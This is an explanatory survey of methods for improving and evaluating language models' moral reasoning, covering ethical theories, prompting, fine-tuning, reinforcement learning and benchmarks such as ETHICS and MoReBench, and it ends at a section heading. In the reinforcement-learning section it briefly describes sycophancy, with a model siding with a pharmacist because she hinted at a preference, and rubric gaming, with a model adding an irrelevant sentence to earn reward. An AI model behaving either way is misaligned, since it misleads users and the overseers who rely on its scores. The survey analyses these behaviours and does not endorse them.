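# Methods for improving the moral reasoning of language models

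## What does it mean to improve a model's moral reasoning?

Moral reasoning is thinking that aims to settle what someone ought to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Reasoning* (2003) describes it as responsible thinking that seeks a well-supported answer to a well-defined question. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, generate text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Many people now ask them moral questions, and companies also run them as agents, which carry out tasks with software tools. Researchers have tried to improve how these models handle ethical questions by writing ethical theories into their instructions, having them criticise themselves or debate one another, giving them professional codes and past cases, and training them on moral judgments or on the quality of moral argument.

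Improvement is harder to define in moral reasoning than in arithmetic, which has an answer key. Two models can give the same answer to a moral question, one because it considered the relevant reasons and the other because the question contained the word "stole".

A hypothetical case helps distinguish the possible meanings of "improve". A hospital pharmacist finds that a trusted colleague has taken small amounts of medicine for an uninsured relative. She must decide whether to report him, but she does not yet know whether this left any patient short of medicine, how ill the relative is, or whether he would stop if she asked.

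### Four abilities, and acting on the answer

In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) divide moral reasoning into four abilities: identifying the morally relevant facts, turning those facts into moral considerations, weighing considerations that conflict, and recommending an action consistent with that weighing. A moral consideration is a fact or value that counts for or against an action, such as a promise or a harm. The verdict is the final judgment on the case, such as "report him" or "that was wrong".

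Moral reasoning starts with noticing what matters morally in a situation. This step is easy to overlook because whoever writes up a case has usually done most of it already. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) points out that people who write test cases leave out irrelevant details and choose verbs such as "steal" that signal what is at stake. To see how much this helps, the researchers gave twelve published cases to six models and to laypeople, and had 590 people compare the answers in pairs. Four of the models were better than the laypeople at identifying the morally relevant features, and none were worse. On twelve new cases, written without the loaded language and with the relevant facts scattered among irrelevant ones, three of the six models were worse than laypeople. Converted into odds of winning, the published estimates imply that Claude 3.7 Sonnet would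 have won about 53 in 100 comparisons with the lay answers on the old cases and about 41 in 100 on the new ones.

That is a real drop, but the experiment has weaknesses. Kilov and colleagues picked the best lay answer for each case, which makes laypeople look better than they typically are. Professional philosophers scored no higher than laypeople, so it is unclear what the assessors were responding to. All six models are also more than a year old.

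Noticing includes seeing what information is missing. The pharmacist ought to find out whether patients went without their medicine, and a model that advises her ought to say so. The guidelines for writing grading criteria in *MoReBench* (2025), a collection of moral dilemmas with criteria written by philosophers, also penalise filling the gap with an unwarranted assumption. For example, a response might assume without evidence that the colleague is selling the medicine and judge him for it.

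A fact such as the relative's lack of insurance becomes a reason only when someone sees that it bears on need, and perhaps on how much blame the colleague deserves. *Beyond Ethical Alignment* (Galatolo, Rappuoli and colleagues, 2025) formalises a closely related step as a function $\psi(q, v) = p$, which takes a situation $q$ and an abstract value $v$ and returns a precept $p$ for that situation. If $q$ is the pharmacy case and $v$ is loyalty, $p$ might be "speak to him before you speak to anyone else". Fairness might yield "treat him as you would treat a colleague you dislike". The function is partial, so some values yield no precept in some situations. Galatolo and colleagues start from values because they doubt that any ready-made precept, such as "do not lie", holds in every situation.

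Some evidence suggests that models know more about what a good moral analysis requires than their ordinary answers show. Zhu and Lazar asked three frontier models to list the criteria that a good analysis of a case should meet, as philosophers had done for *MoReBench*. Across 100 cases, the models' lists covered 84 to 89 percent of the philosophers' content. When the same models discussed the cases instead, their answers scored 68 to 72 percent against the philosophers' criteria. A method that raises scores may therefore be drawing out knowledge the model already had. The comparison probably favors the lists, because a long list covers more points than an essay and another language model judged the matches. Zhu and Lazar also deny that good reasoning means naming as many considerations as possible.

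Philosophers disagree most about how to weigh conflicting moral considerations. W. D. Ross, a twentieth-century British philosopher, described prima facie duties, each of which binds unless a conflicting duty overrides it. In his example, a promise to meet someone gives way when keeping it would mean failing to prevent a serious accident. Ross saw no general rule for ranking such duties. John Stuart Mill thought that choosing rationally between conflicting considerations requires one ultimate standard, while John Rawls held that people can adjust their principles and particular judgments to each other until they fit together, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on moral reasoning recounts. So there is no agreed standard for judging whether a model has weighed considerations correctly. Evaluators can still check whether an answer gives a reason for its ranking and whether the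 model ranks the considerations the same way in a similar case.

The verdict should then follow from the reasons. A response to the pharmacist might offer four reasons for a private conversation, none for going to the management, and end with "report him immediately". It may pass if graded only on its verdict. Galatolo and colleagues call a model that reaches right answers for wrong reasons highly unreliable, especially on new or ambiguous cases. This fault is hard to test for. Zhu and Lazar concede that grading by lists of criteria does not detect it, because an evaluator would have to look for logical fallacies and for coherence with the main argument.

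Reasoning well about a moral question is different from acting on the conclusion, though people often conflate the two. *From Isolated Tasks to Structured Capabilities* (2026), a taxonomy of model skills, separates moral judgment from moral motivation, which it defines as consistency between stated principles and outputs, and from moral implementation, which is carrying out a decision despite risk or opposition. The distinction matters little for a chatbot that only advises the pharmacist, since, as Galatolo and colleagues note, one need not be an ethical agent to give valid moral advice. It matters a good deal if the hospital lets a model run the stock system and file reports by itself.

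In *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026) put nine frontier models into three simulated jobs. In one, an agent monitoring an industrial site detects a chemical leak. It has been instructed to await legal review, but the evidence points to immediate intervention. The researchers wrote five paraphrases of each scenario at each of five levels of severity and ran every combination 100 times. Rewording a scenario without changing any morally relevant fact shifted the rate at which a model took a given action by up to 99 percentage points. No model behaved coherently across all three jobs. The experiment recorded only actions, so it does not measure a gap between what the models would advise and what they do. But such inconsistent behavior makes it risky to infer a model's conduct from the quality of its moral essays.

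### How three ethical theories judge the pharmacist's case

An ethical framework is a general theory of what makes actions right. *Consequentialism* (Vallentyne, 2006) names three main approaches: consequentialism, deontology and virtue theory.

Consequentialists judge acts by their outcomes, and utilitarianism is the best-known form of this view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* describes the classic version, on which an act is right if and only if it produces a greater total balance of good over bad than any other act open to the agent, with each person's welfare counted equally. A past promise matters only through the effects of breaking it. A utilitarian pharmacist would compare the outcomes of reporting the colleague, talking to him, and keeping quiet. She would consider the patients who may need the medicine, the relative's health, the colleague's livelihood,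 and the damage unreliable records do to the pharmacy. Her friendship with him would matter only through its effects, such as the pain of losing it.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007), the most familiar versions of deontology hold that no amount of good can justify certain choices, and that people have special obligations to their own children, their friends and anyone they have made a promise to. A deontologist would probably say that the colleague took what was not his and that a good cause does not undo this. What the pharmacist must do is a separate question. Many deontologists distinguish doing harm from allowing it, so her silence may be less serious than falsifying the stock count to cover for him, which would be her own wrong. But if she has promised to report losses, silence breaks her word. She may also owe the colleague something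 as a friend, and careful deontologists could disagree about what she should do.

In virtue ethics, the right act is what a person of good character would do. Aristotle thought that character affects how people see a situation, so cowards overestimate dangers and the rash underestimate them. A virtue ethicist would therefore look at the pharmacist's motives. Her reluctance to report may come from compassion, or from dread of an unpleasant confrontation that she has learned to call loyalty. An honest and kind person in her place would at least not pretend to have seen nothing.

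The three could still agree on what she should do. She speaks to the colleague at once, tells him that he must stop taking the medicine and own up, and helps the relative get it legally. If he refuses, or if patients went short of medicine, she reports him. A utilitarian can accept this plan because it prevents most of the harm and has only modest downsides. A deontologist can accept it, at least where she has no duty to report immediately, because she deceives nobody and gives her friend a fair chance. A virtue ethicist can accept it because it takes courage and kindness. But their agreement depends on the facts. If the medicine was surplus that the hospital was about to destroy, and nobody would ever find out, the utilitarian would have almost no reason to report him, but the deontologist would still object to the taking.

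People who disagree about moral theory often agree about particular cases, and the law relies on such agreement. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein speaks here of "incompletely theorized judgments". So when a language model reaches the same verdict as people do, this does not show which theory, if any, produced the model's verdict.

Value pluralism is the view that there are several basic values, none of which reduces to the others. A pluralist pharmacist has to weigh loyalty against patient safety without converting both into units of welfare. Some pluralists believe that certain values cannot be compared at all, and that a few dilemmas therefore have no resolution. Pluralism is compatible with consequentialism, since a consequentialist may count knowledge or friendship as good in itself, alongside pleasure.

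Moral uncertainty is uncertainty about which ethical theory or principle is correct, as opposed to uncertainty about the facts. The pharmacist may learn exactly which doses went missing and whom this affected, and still not know whether outcomes are all that matters. Philosophers have proposed ways to take several theories into account in one decision. Declining to act can also be a valid response to moral uncertainty, so Libert and colleagues do not penalise an agent that consistently waits for human input.

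### Ways to change a model, and what they cost

One can change a language model's output by changing the text it receives or its parameters, the billions of numbers that its developers set during training.

Changing the text a model receives takes fewer resources than training it. The model's instructions and question are its prompt, and prompting means wording them to get better answers. For the pharmacist, a prompt might read "list everyone affected before you judge" or "judge this as a utilitarian would". A user may also tell the model to check and revise its answer, which researchers call self-correction when the model receives no outside information. Prompting needs no training data and no access to the parameters, but longer prompts and answers take more computing time at every use. The effect also lasts only as long as the instruction is there, and a small change of wording may undo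 it.

Retrieval gives a model knowledge by searching a collection of texts, such as pharmacists' codes of conduct and past disciplinary cases, and adding the closest passages to the prompt. Someone has to assemble the collection and keep it current, and a passage that resembles the case only superficially can mislead the model. Developers can also have several models, or several copies of one, discuss a case. One might argue as a utilitarian and another as a deontologist before a final step merges their views. Five participants produce fifteen answers over three rounds, compared with one answer from a single model.

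Training changes the parameters themselves, so the effect stays when the prompt is gone. In supervised fine-tuning, developers take a finished model and train it further on example inputs paired with the outputs they want. For an input $x$ and a desired output made up of word-pieces $y_1, \dots, y_T$, training lowers the quantity

$$-\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}),$$

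where $p_\theta$ is the probability that the model with parameters $\theta$ assigns to each piece, given everything before it. In plain words, the desired answer becomes more likely. People must write or check the examples, or have a stronger model write them, and the developers need access to the parameters or to a vendor's fine-tuning service. Further training can also damage abilities that have nothing to do with ethics. The choice of examples decides what the model can pick up. If they contain only verdicts, and every person in them who takes something without permission is in the wrong, the model may learn that taking is wrong and nothing about uninsured relatives.

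In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to the same question, each answer gets a score, and training raises the probability of the higher-scoring answers, so no example answer is needed. The score of answer $y$ to question $x$ is the reward, $r(x, y)$, and the aim is to maximise its average over the answers the model itself produces. A program can compute the reward for a sum but not for the pharmacist's dilemma, where it has to come from people or from a judge model, a language model that grades answers. Judge models often use a rubric, a weighted list of yes-or-no criteria such as "mentions possible harm to patients".

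Reinforcement learning takes a lot of compute because it requires generating and grading many answers per question, and the reward only approximates good reasoning. Rewarding human approval can encourage sycophancy, the tendency to side with the user whatever the merits. For example, a model might tell a pharmacist that staying silent is wise because she hinted that she would prefer to. If a rubric is used instead, small differences in its phrasing can change the grade. Zhu and Lazar matched 5,181 pairs of criteria that made the same or nearly the same moral point, one written by a philosopher and one by a model, and had a judge model apply both to the same answers. The answers met the philosophers' version 81.4 percent of the time and the models' version 89.4 percent. A model in training adapts to whichever version it is trained on. If the rubric only checks whether an answer mentions the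 patients, the model can earn the reward by adding a sentence about them that has no bearing on its verdict.

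## How can anyone tell whether moral reasoning has improved?

Researchers have tested models' moral reasoning by comparing their verdicts with people's, by grading their written reasons against a rubric, and by asking people which answers they find better. Scores on any of these tests can rise without any change in the reasoning.

### Tests that grade the verdict

The best-known test of verdicts is ETHICS, a collection of more than 130,000 examples that Dan Hendrycks and colleagues published in *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (2020). It has five subsets, each with its own kind of question:

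- Justice: is this a reasonable excuse for treating someone differently, or a reasonable claim about what someone deserves?
- Deontology: does this reason excuse someone from a request, or does this duty follow from the person's role?
- Virtue ethics: does the person in this scene show a given trait, such as honesty?
- Utilitarianism: which of two experiences is more pleasant for the person having it?
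- Commonsense morality: did the narrator do something clearly wrong?

Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk supplied most of the examples and labels, and the researchers discarded cases the workers disagreed on. The longer commonsense stories come from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers kept only posts on which voters overwhelmingly agreed.

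Keeping only the cases on which voters agree produces a clean answer key, but it removes the cases that people find difficult. Voters would probably split over the pharmacist whose colleague takes medicine for an uninsured relative, so the dataset would exclude her case but include one in which the colleague sold the medicine to pay for a holiday. The utilitarian subset is also narrower than its name suggests, because ranking one person's experiences by pleasantness involves no trade-off between people. Since developers have trained models on these labels, a model may score highly only because it has seen many similar examples.

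High scores on such tests do not guarantee sound moral reasoning. Kilov and colleagues cite a 2022 paper by Albrecht, Kitanidis and Fetterman, which found that models with "superhuman" scores on ethics datasets still made moral errors that people rarely make. The paper also found that rewording a case without changing its moral content could reverse a model's verdict.

Nino Scherrer and colleagues dealt with disagreement more directly in *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (2023). Their test, MoralChoice, has 687 low-ambiguity scenarios, such as whether to stop for a pedestrian, and 680 high-ambiguity ones, such as whether to tell a white lie. Each offers two actions. The researchers put the scenarios to 28 models in several wordings and estimated the probability $p$ that a model would choose the first action. They measured a model's uncertainty by its entropy,

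$$H = -p \log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p),$$

which is 0 if the model always makes the same choice and 1 if it is equally likely to choose either action. A model that makes the same choice 95 times in 100 has an entropy of about 0.29. High entropy may mean that a model is evenly balanced, or that it changes its answer whenever the wording changes, so the researchers also measured agreement between wordings.

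In MoralChoice, most models chose the commonsense action in the low-ambiguity scenarios and were uncertain in the high-ambiguity ones, although some commercial models had clear preferences there too. Because the high-ambiguity scenarios have no correct answers, MoralChoice can show that training made a model more decisive about white lies, but not whether the model reasons about them better.

### Why grade the reasons?

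*Beyond Verdicts*, by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, surveys 69 papers that evaluated the moral competence of language models. All but one tested verdicts, and 52 compared the models' judgments with a reference answer. Only 27 assessed the quality of the reasoning. None investigated whether the reasons a model gave actually led to its verdict.

Their main objection to answer keys is that reasonable people disagree about most complex moral problems. A majority vote does not solve this, because majority views can contradict each other. Suppose three pharmacists agree that a colleague should be reported if, and only if, patients went short and the hospital's rules cover the loss. Ann accepts both claims and would report him. Ben accepts only that patients went short, and Cara accepts only that the rules cover the loss, so neither would report him. A majority accepts each claim, but a majority also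 rejects the conclusion that follows from them, that he should be reported.

Kilov and colleagues add a comparison with arithmetic. A system that perfectly predicted people's answers to arithmetic questions would reproduce their mistakes, and nobody would call it good at arithmetic. Snoswell and colleagues would rather hold a model to the standard that people in a pluralistic society hold each other to. The model should give verdicts within a reasonable range, have adequate reasons for them, treat similar cases alike, and make only reasonable mistakes.

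The argument for grading reasoning instead of verdicts works better for hard cases than for easy ones. If a model advises a pharmacist to falsify stock records, even excellent reasoning does not make up for it. Checking that verdicts stay within a reasonable range is itself a verdict test. Verdict tests also have the practical advantage that a model cannot raise its score by writing more.

### How MoReBench grades an answer

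*MoReBench* is one of the largest attempts to grade the reasons models give. Fifty-three people with training in moral philosophy, about two thirds of them with doctorates, wrote rubrics for its 1,000 cases. A second expert reviewed each rubric. The final rubrics contain 23,018 criteria, with 20 to 49 per case. The model advises a person in about 59 percent of the cases and decides what to do itself in the rest.

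Each criterion has a weight from −3 (critically detrimental) to +3 (critically important) and belongs to one of five dimensions. Identifying (noticing the relevant considerations) accounts for 39 percent of the criteria and logical process (weighing those considerations against each other) for 24 percent. The others are helpful outcome (16 percent), clear process (13 percent) and harmless outcome (8 percent).

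A judge model reads the answer and decides, for each criterion, whether the answer meets it. If $w_j$ is the weight of criterion $j$, the score for a case is

$$s = 100 \times \frac{\sum_j |w_j|\,c_j}{\sum_j |w_j|},$$

where $c_j$ is 1 if the answer meets a positive criterion or avoids a negative one, and 0 otherwise. The equation printed in *MoReBench* would give values between −1 and 1. The formula above follows the paper's verbal description, on which a perfect answer scores 100 and the worst possible answer scores 0.

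Suppose a model tells the pharmacist, "Patients may have gone without. Talk to him today, and report him tomorrow if he has not reported himself." This answer would score as follows on four criteria invented for this example.

| Criterion | Weight | Dimension | Result | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes that patients may have gone without medicine | +3 | Identifying | Met | 3 of 3 |
| Explains how loyalty to the colleague weighs against patient safety | +2 | Logical process | Not met | 0 of 2 |
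| Recommends a definite course of action | +3 | Helpful outcome | Met | 3 of 3 |
| Advises altering the stock records to hide the loss | −3 | Harmless outcome | Avoided | 3 of 3 |

The answer earns 9 of 11 points, a score of 82, although it gives no reason for talking to the colleague before reporting him. A blank page would earn 3 of 11 points, a score of 27, because it does not advise fraud. Real rubrics give less credit for blank answers. Going by the published distribution of weights, a blank page would score about 10 on the whole benchmark.

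The rubrics passed two checks. For 30 cases, experts wrote essays that were deliberately of low, medium or high quality, and the scores distinguished the three levels. Other experts then wrote high-quality essays defending the opposite conclusions. The two high-quality groups averaged 0.53 and 0.55 out of 1, a difference well within chance, so the rubrics don't seem to favor one side of a dilemma, at least in this small sample. Even careful human essays fell far short of full marks, which matters when interpreting a model's score of 70.

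The choice of judge model matters too. The researchers compared candidate judges with human experts on 7,176 decisions and chose GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, because it was nearly as accurate as GPT-5 and cost about an eightieth as much. Its lowest F1 score, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 100, was 76. Random errors of that size mostly cancel out over thousands of criteria, but if the judge consistently preferred a certain style of writing, a method that trains a model to write in that style would appear to improve its reasoning.

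Longer answers also tend to meet more criteria. In several model families the smallest or middle-sized model scored highest, and the researchers suspect this is because smaller models spell out more of their reasoning. They therefore added a second score, MoReBench-Hard, which divides a model's average score by the average length of its answers in thousands of characters. A model that scores 70 with answers averaging 2,000 characters drops to 35. This correction is severe, since doubling an answer's length rarely doubles its relevant points, and it could reward a model for becoming terse.

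The main results come from grading the thinking traces of fourteen models, the intermediate text that a reasoning model writes before its final answer. On average, the models satisfied 81 percent of the harmlessness criteria but only 48 percent of those for logical process. Some of that gap arises because a trace can satisfy a negative criterion by never raising the subject. Comparisons between companies also need care, because the open models' traces were complete, whereas those of closed models such as GPT-5 were usually summaries.

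A smaller set, MoReBench-Theory, has 150 cases for testing whether a model can reason under a named theory. The researchers gave the model a definition of the theory along with the case, and experts wrote the rubric from within that theory. There are 30 cases for each of five theories. Two of them are Benthamite act utilitarianism and Aristotelian virtue ethics, and the other three are:

- Kantian deontology, on which it is wrong to act on a principle that one could not consistently will everyone to act on.
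- Scanlonian contractualism, on which an act is wrong if principles that nobody could reasonably reject would forbid it.
- Gauthierian contractarianism, on which morality consists of the rules that rational, self-interested people would agree to in a fair bargain.

Models averaged 66 on the Kantian cases and 65 on the utilitarian ones, compared with 58 for virtue ethics and 57 for contractarianism. These scores measure how well a model applies a theory and do not measure whether its judgment is sound. For example, a model could score higher on the utilitarian cases by becoming worse at identifying considerations that utilitarianism leaves out.

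### Does MoReBench underrate the models?

In June 2026 Zhu and Lazar argued that the low scores are due more to the test than to the models. Part of their evidence is that frontier models covered more of the human criteria when writing rubrics than when writing essays.

They also examined the human criteria. *MoReBench*'s instructions required each criterion to describe something most good answers would contain, not one particular line of argument. Many criteria seem to break this rule. For example, in a case about a risky Himalayan climb, an answer earns two points for identifying a climber called Alex as the strongest member of the team, which a good answer might not mention.

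Zhu and Lazar had GPT-5.4 check all 11,450 criteria in the public half of the benchmark and rewrite those that broke the rule, with Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewing the changes. This changed 44 percent of the criteria. One criterion had rewarded answers for saying that habitually ignoring a therapist's advice sets a bad precedent. The new version rewards any answer that addresses the importance of the therapist's recommendation and the patient's reasons for hesitating. The average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3 for the same answers.

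On the rewritten criteria, the average score of three frontier models rose from 58.5 to 96.3, and that of two small models rose from 54.1 to 94.4. Gains this large are a serious problem for anyone who reads a score of 70 as evidence of weak reasoning, but it is less clear that the models reason well. A criterion that nearly every answer meets cannot distinguish good answers from bad ones. Zhu and Lazar conclude that even small models organise moral considerations well, but scores would also rise this much if the new criteria were too easy. Grading the deliberately weak essays from *MoReBench* with the rewritten rubrics could test this, but Zhu and Lazar do not report doing so.

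Models also judged which criteria broke the rule. Three judge models from different companies all rated the human criteria less general than the model-written ones, so the result was not specific to GPT-5.4. But in a sample of 100 cases, only 24 percent of the human criteria failed with all three judges, about half the share that GPT-5.4 and Gemini changed.

The coverage figures have a similar weakness. LLaMA 3.2 3B wrote rubrics that covered 81.2 percent of the human criteria, slightly less than the frontier models' rubrics did. LLaMA 3.1 8B covered 86.2 percent, more than Gemini 2.5 Pro. Yet the essays of these two small models scored only about 54, well below those of the frontier models. Small models may be able to identify moral considerations nearly as well as large ones but be worse at using them in an essay. Alternatively, the measure may be lenient. For each human criterion, the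 judge model answered yes or no to whether anything in the model's rubric made the same underlying point, so a general entry such as "considers the effects on everyone involved" could match many criteria.

Comparing a model's rubric for one dilemma with the human rubric for an unrelated dilemma would help to separate these explanations. If the judge still found 60 percent coverage, a score of 81 would mean little. Zhu and Lazar do not report this control, but a stricter comparison in their appendix suggests that the judge's leniency is at least part of the explanation. When they used a numerical measure of similarity in meaning with a fixed cut-off, the models' criteria matched only 53.5 percent of the human concepts. That figure is probably too low because, as they warn, two criteria can express the same concern and still fall below the cut-off. The true coverage may lie between this figure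 and the judge's, and it is unclear how much of a frontier model's advantage over a tiny one the measure can detect.

### Asking people which answer is better

Another approach is to ask people to rate the answers. In *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (2025), Danica Dillion and colleagues ran two studies with American participants. In the first, 501 people rated moral explanations from GPT-3.5 and from a representative sample of Americans. In the second, 900 people rated advice from GPT-4o and from "The Ethicist", a *New York Times* column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. They rated GPT-4o's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's.

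The word "perceived" in the title is important. The raters' preference for GPT-4o would be strong evidence of sound moral reasoning if they could reliably recognise it, but they may also respond to fluency, warmth or length. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) had 299 American adults rate moral evaluations without knowing whether a person or GPT-4 had written them. GPT-4's evaluations got higher ratings on almost every dimension. When the researchers then asked who had written each one, participants guessed correctly more often than chance, so something in the writing set the two apart. Study design can reduce this problem. In a pilot study for *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, researchers gave GPT-4 a sample of Appiah's writing to imitate before comparing its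 advice with his.

Kilov and colleagues asked raters more specific questions. For each pair of answers, raters decided which one better identified the morally relevant features, weighted them, linked them to reasons, reached a clear conclusion, and recognised what further information was needed. The researchers then estimated a strength $\beta$ for each source of answers, using a model in which

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\beta_i-\beta_j)}},$$

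with the lay answers fixed at $\beta = 0$. Weighting showed much the same drop as noticing. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's estimate fell from 0.18 on the published cases to −0.34 on the new ones, or from 54 to 42 wins in 100 comparisons with the lay answers.

The 586 raters' ratings of the new cases showed no significant difference between models and laypeople in linking features to reasons or in drawing conclusions. So the models' weakness was in noticing and weighting features, and a training method that improves only the later steps might not correct it. However, Kilov and colleagues caution that answers to the earlier questions affected answers to the later ones.

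Irrelevant details may not be the only cause of the drop between the two experiments. The second experiment used lay answers from a new group of people, and most of its raters lived in the United Kingdom, whereas most of the earlier raters lived in North America. GPT-4o helped rewrite the new cases, and it was among the models that did not fall behind laypeople on noticing. Style may also have mattered, since the researchers did not rephrase the human and model answers to sound alike.

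A cleaner design would keep each dilemma fixed and change only the distracting material. Shaw and colleagues used a similar design in *Are language models sensitive to morally irrelevant distractors?* (2026) and, according to Zhu and Lazar, found that incidental emotional context could shift models' moral judgments by more than 30 percent even in low-ambiguity scenarios. If a method raises a model's scores on tidy cases, evaluators should therefore retest the model on the same cases with irrelevant material added.

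## Does prompting with ethical theories improve answers?

Writing an ethical theory into the prompt usually raises test scores by a few percentage points. But in a comparison of twelve open models, a prompt built on a theory did barely better than one that told the model to reason before answering. Models also often drift away from the theory they are given.

### Ways to put a theory into a prompt

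Prompts of this sort do one or more of the following:

- Name a theory: "judge this as a utilitarian would".
- Give the theory's decision procedure: "list everyone affected, estimate what each gains or loses under each option, and choose the option with the best total".
- Assign a role, such as moral philosopher or ethics expert.
- Ask for the values at stake before any verdict.
- Ask for answers under several theories before a single verdict.

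Here are two prompts for the pharmacist's case. The expert prompt adapts a template that Ding, Jiang and colleagues used in *Pull or Not to Pull?* (2025):

> You are an ethics expert guided by deontology. A hospital pharmacist finds that a trusted colleague took small amounts of medicine for an uninsured relative. Should she report him? Answer "yes" or "no", then explain.

The stepwise prompt asks for more work before the verdict:

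> A hospital pharmacist has found that a trusted colleague took small amounts of medicine for an uninsured relative. Should she report him?  
> Step 1: List the people affected and any missing facts you need.  
> Step 2: List the values at stake and what each one supports.  
> Step 3: Judge the case as a utilitarian, as a deontologist and as a virtue ethicist.  
> Step 4: Compare the three judgments, then give your verdict and main reason.

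With the expert prompt, the model has to infer from one word which duties matter and how strict they are. It also writes its verdict before its explanation, so the explanation cannot influence the verdict unless the model reasons privately first.

The stepwise prompt makes the model look for missing facts, such as whether any patient went without medicine, and give its verdict last. The answer may be several times as long, which takes more compute. The prompt also has no rule for what to do when the three theories disagree. A model could write three competent paragraphs in Step 3 and then give the same verdict it would have given without them.

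### Early results

Chain-of-thought prompting has a model write out intermediate steps before its answer. *When to Make Exceptions* (Jin, Levine et al., 2022) adapts it to moral questions with a prompt called MoralCoT, which follows a contractualist account of how people decide when someone may break a rule. On this account, people consider whether breaking the rule would defeat its purpose, who would benefit or be harmed, and by how much.

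MoralCoT was tested on MoralExceptQA, a set of 148 short cases about three rules: no cutting in line, no interfering with other people's property, and no cannonballing into the pool at a summer camp. The correct answer is the one most American participants gave. For example, 88 percent of participants would let a diabetic who urgently needs sugar order without waiting, but only 5 percent would let a traveler whose flight leaves in three hours skip to the front. MoralCoT ran on InstructGPT, an OpenAI model from before ChatGPT, and beat the best of seven existing models by 6.2 percent in F1.

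It is unclear how much of this gain would carry over to other moral questions, such as the pharmacist's case, that were not generated from a template. The researchers produced the test cases by varying the same features that the contractualist account treats as decisive, so a prompt that follows the account directs the model to exactly the features that differ between cases.

In *Let's Do a Thought Experiment* (2023), Ma and colleagues had a model ask and answer counterfactual questions about a case before judging it. On Moral Scenarios, part of a widely used multiple-choice exam for language models, this improved accuracy by 9 to 16 percent over other prompts without worked examples. Adding five worked examples raised accuracy to as much as 80 percent. Ordinary chain-of-thought prompting lowered accuracy by about 4 percent. In *Rethinking Machine Ethics* (2023), Zhou and colleagues put established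 moral theories into the prompt instead of training models on crowd opinions, and reported that this worked on datasets derived from moral theories. As with MoReBench-Theory, success on these datasets shows only that a model can apply a theory.

### A comparison of twelve open models

Chakraborty, Wang and Jurgens (2025), in *Structured Moral Reasoning in Language Models*, compared many more prompts. They tested twelve open models from the LLaMA, Mistral, Qwen, Olmo and Phi families, with between 3 billion and 123 billion parameters. None is a reasoning model.

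The prompts fell into three groups. The simplest asked either for a bare answer or for reasons followed by an answer. Another group combined a value system with an ethical theory. There were four value systems, including Schwartz's list of ten universal values such as benevolence, security and conformity, and eight theories, including utilitarianism, deontology, virtue ethics and care ethics, which puts empathy and relationships first. The model first judged the case as someone who holds the value system, and then checked that judgment as someone who believes the theory. The last group named no value system or full theory and instead prescribed a way of thinking:

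- going step by step through the aspects of the case
- weighing harms against benefits
- taking the perspective of each person affected
- imagining alternative versions of the case
- tracing short-term and long-term consequences
- reasoning from first principles, which means breaking the case into basic truths and deriving a conclusion from them

Testing every prompt on every model would have taken a lot of compute, so Chakraborty and colleagues first tried the value-and-theory pairs and the six ways of thinking on two models, LLaMA-3.1 8B and Mistral-Nemo. Of the 32 pairs, Schwartz's values with care ethics had the highest average accuracy, 62.7 percent, slightly above the 62.3 percent for a pair that included deontology. First-principles reasoning was the best way of thinking. Imagining alternatives, the one most similar to the 2023 thought experiments, gave less consistent results. They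 then tested the best pair and first-principles reasoning on all twelve models.

The four test sets ask for rather different things:

- Value Kaleidoscope gives a situation and one value, and asks whether the value supports or opposes the action. GPT-4 wrote the labels and people checked them.
- UniMoral gives a dilemma and two options. In the published examples it also gives a short self-description of the person whose choice the model has to match.
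- MoralExceptQA is the set of 148 cases about breaking rules.
- From ETHICS, Chakraborty and colleagues used the harder test cases of the deontology subset.

Averaging the published scores over the twelve models gives the following accuracies, in percent.

| Test set | Cases | Answer only | Reasons, then answer | Schwartz's values and care ethics | First principles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value Kaleidoscope | 18,387 | 68.5 | 72.4 | 73.0 | 73.8 |
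| UniMoral | 582 | 63.8 | 65.7 | 67.0 | 69.3 |
| MoralExceptQA | 148 | 58.3 | 61.6 | 63.1 | 67.2 |
| ETHICS, deontology | 3,536 | 59.1 | 63.5 | 61.4 | 67.7 |

Chakraborty and colleagues estimated the overall gains with a regression that controls for the model and the dataset. Compared with a bare answer, asking for reasons added 3.6 points, prompting with Schwartz's values and care ethics added 3.7, and prompting with first principles added 7.3. The values and the theory together therefore added about a tenth of a point more than a plain request for reasons. On ETHICS, eight of the twelve models scored lower with the theory prompt than with the plain request. Care ethics may be poorly suited to questions about duties and excuses, which would be a problem for anyone who has to choose a theory before knowing what kind of question will come up.

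The regression explains 92 percent of the variation in scores, which Chakraborty and colleagues take as confirmation that the structure of the prompt is central. But the regression also includes the model and the dataset, which probably account for most of the 92 percent. On Value Kaleidoscope, for instance, the best and worst models scored 27 points apart when asked only for an answer.

They also contradict themselves about which models benefit most, writing in one place that large models gain more from structured prompts and in another that small and medium-sized models do. Their scores suggest that size hardly matters. Prompting with first principles added an average of 7.4 points for small models, 7.0 for medium and 6.6 for large, and the theory prompt added between 3.5 and 3.8 points in each group.

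The gains also look less impressive next to simple guessing. In MoralExceptQA, the correct answer is to keep the rule in 90 of the 148 cases, so always answering "keep the rule" would score 61 percent. On average, the models scored below that when they answered without giving reasons, and 67 percent with first principles. On Value Kaleidoscope, the smallest model tended to answer "support" when it gave no reasons. With first principles, it got more of the "oppose" cases right and fewer of the "support" cases, so part of its gain came from answering "oppose" more often.

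The largest gain, 7.3 points, came from the first-principles prompt, but the version printed in the paper's appendix includes the correct label and an instruction to argue for it. This is probably a copying error, since Chakraborty and colleagues write that they supplied labels only when preparing training data, and accuracies between 54 and 79 percent would be strangely low for models that had been given the answer. Even so, other researchers cannot tell which wording produced the gain.

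### Teaching a small model to write the reasons

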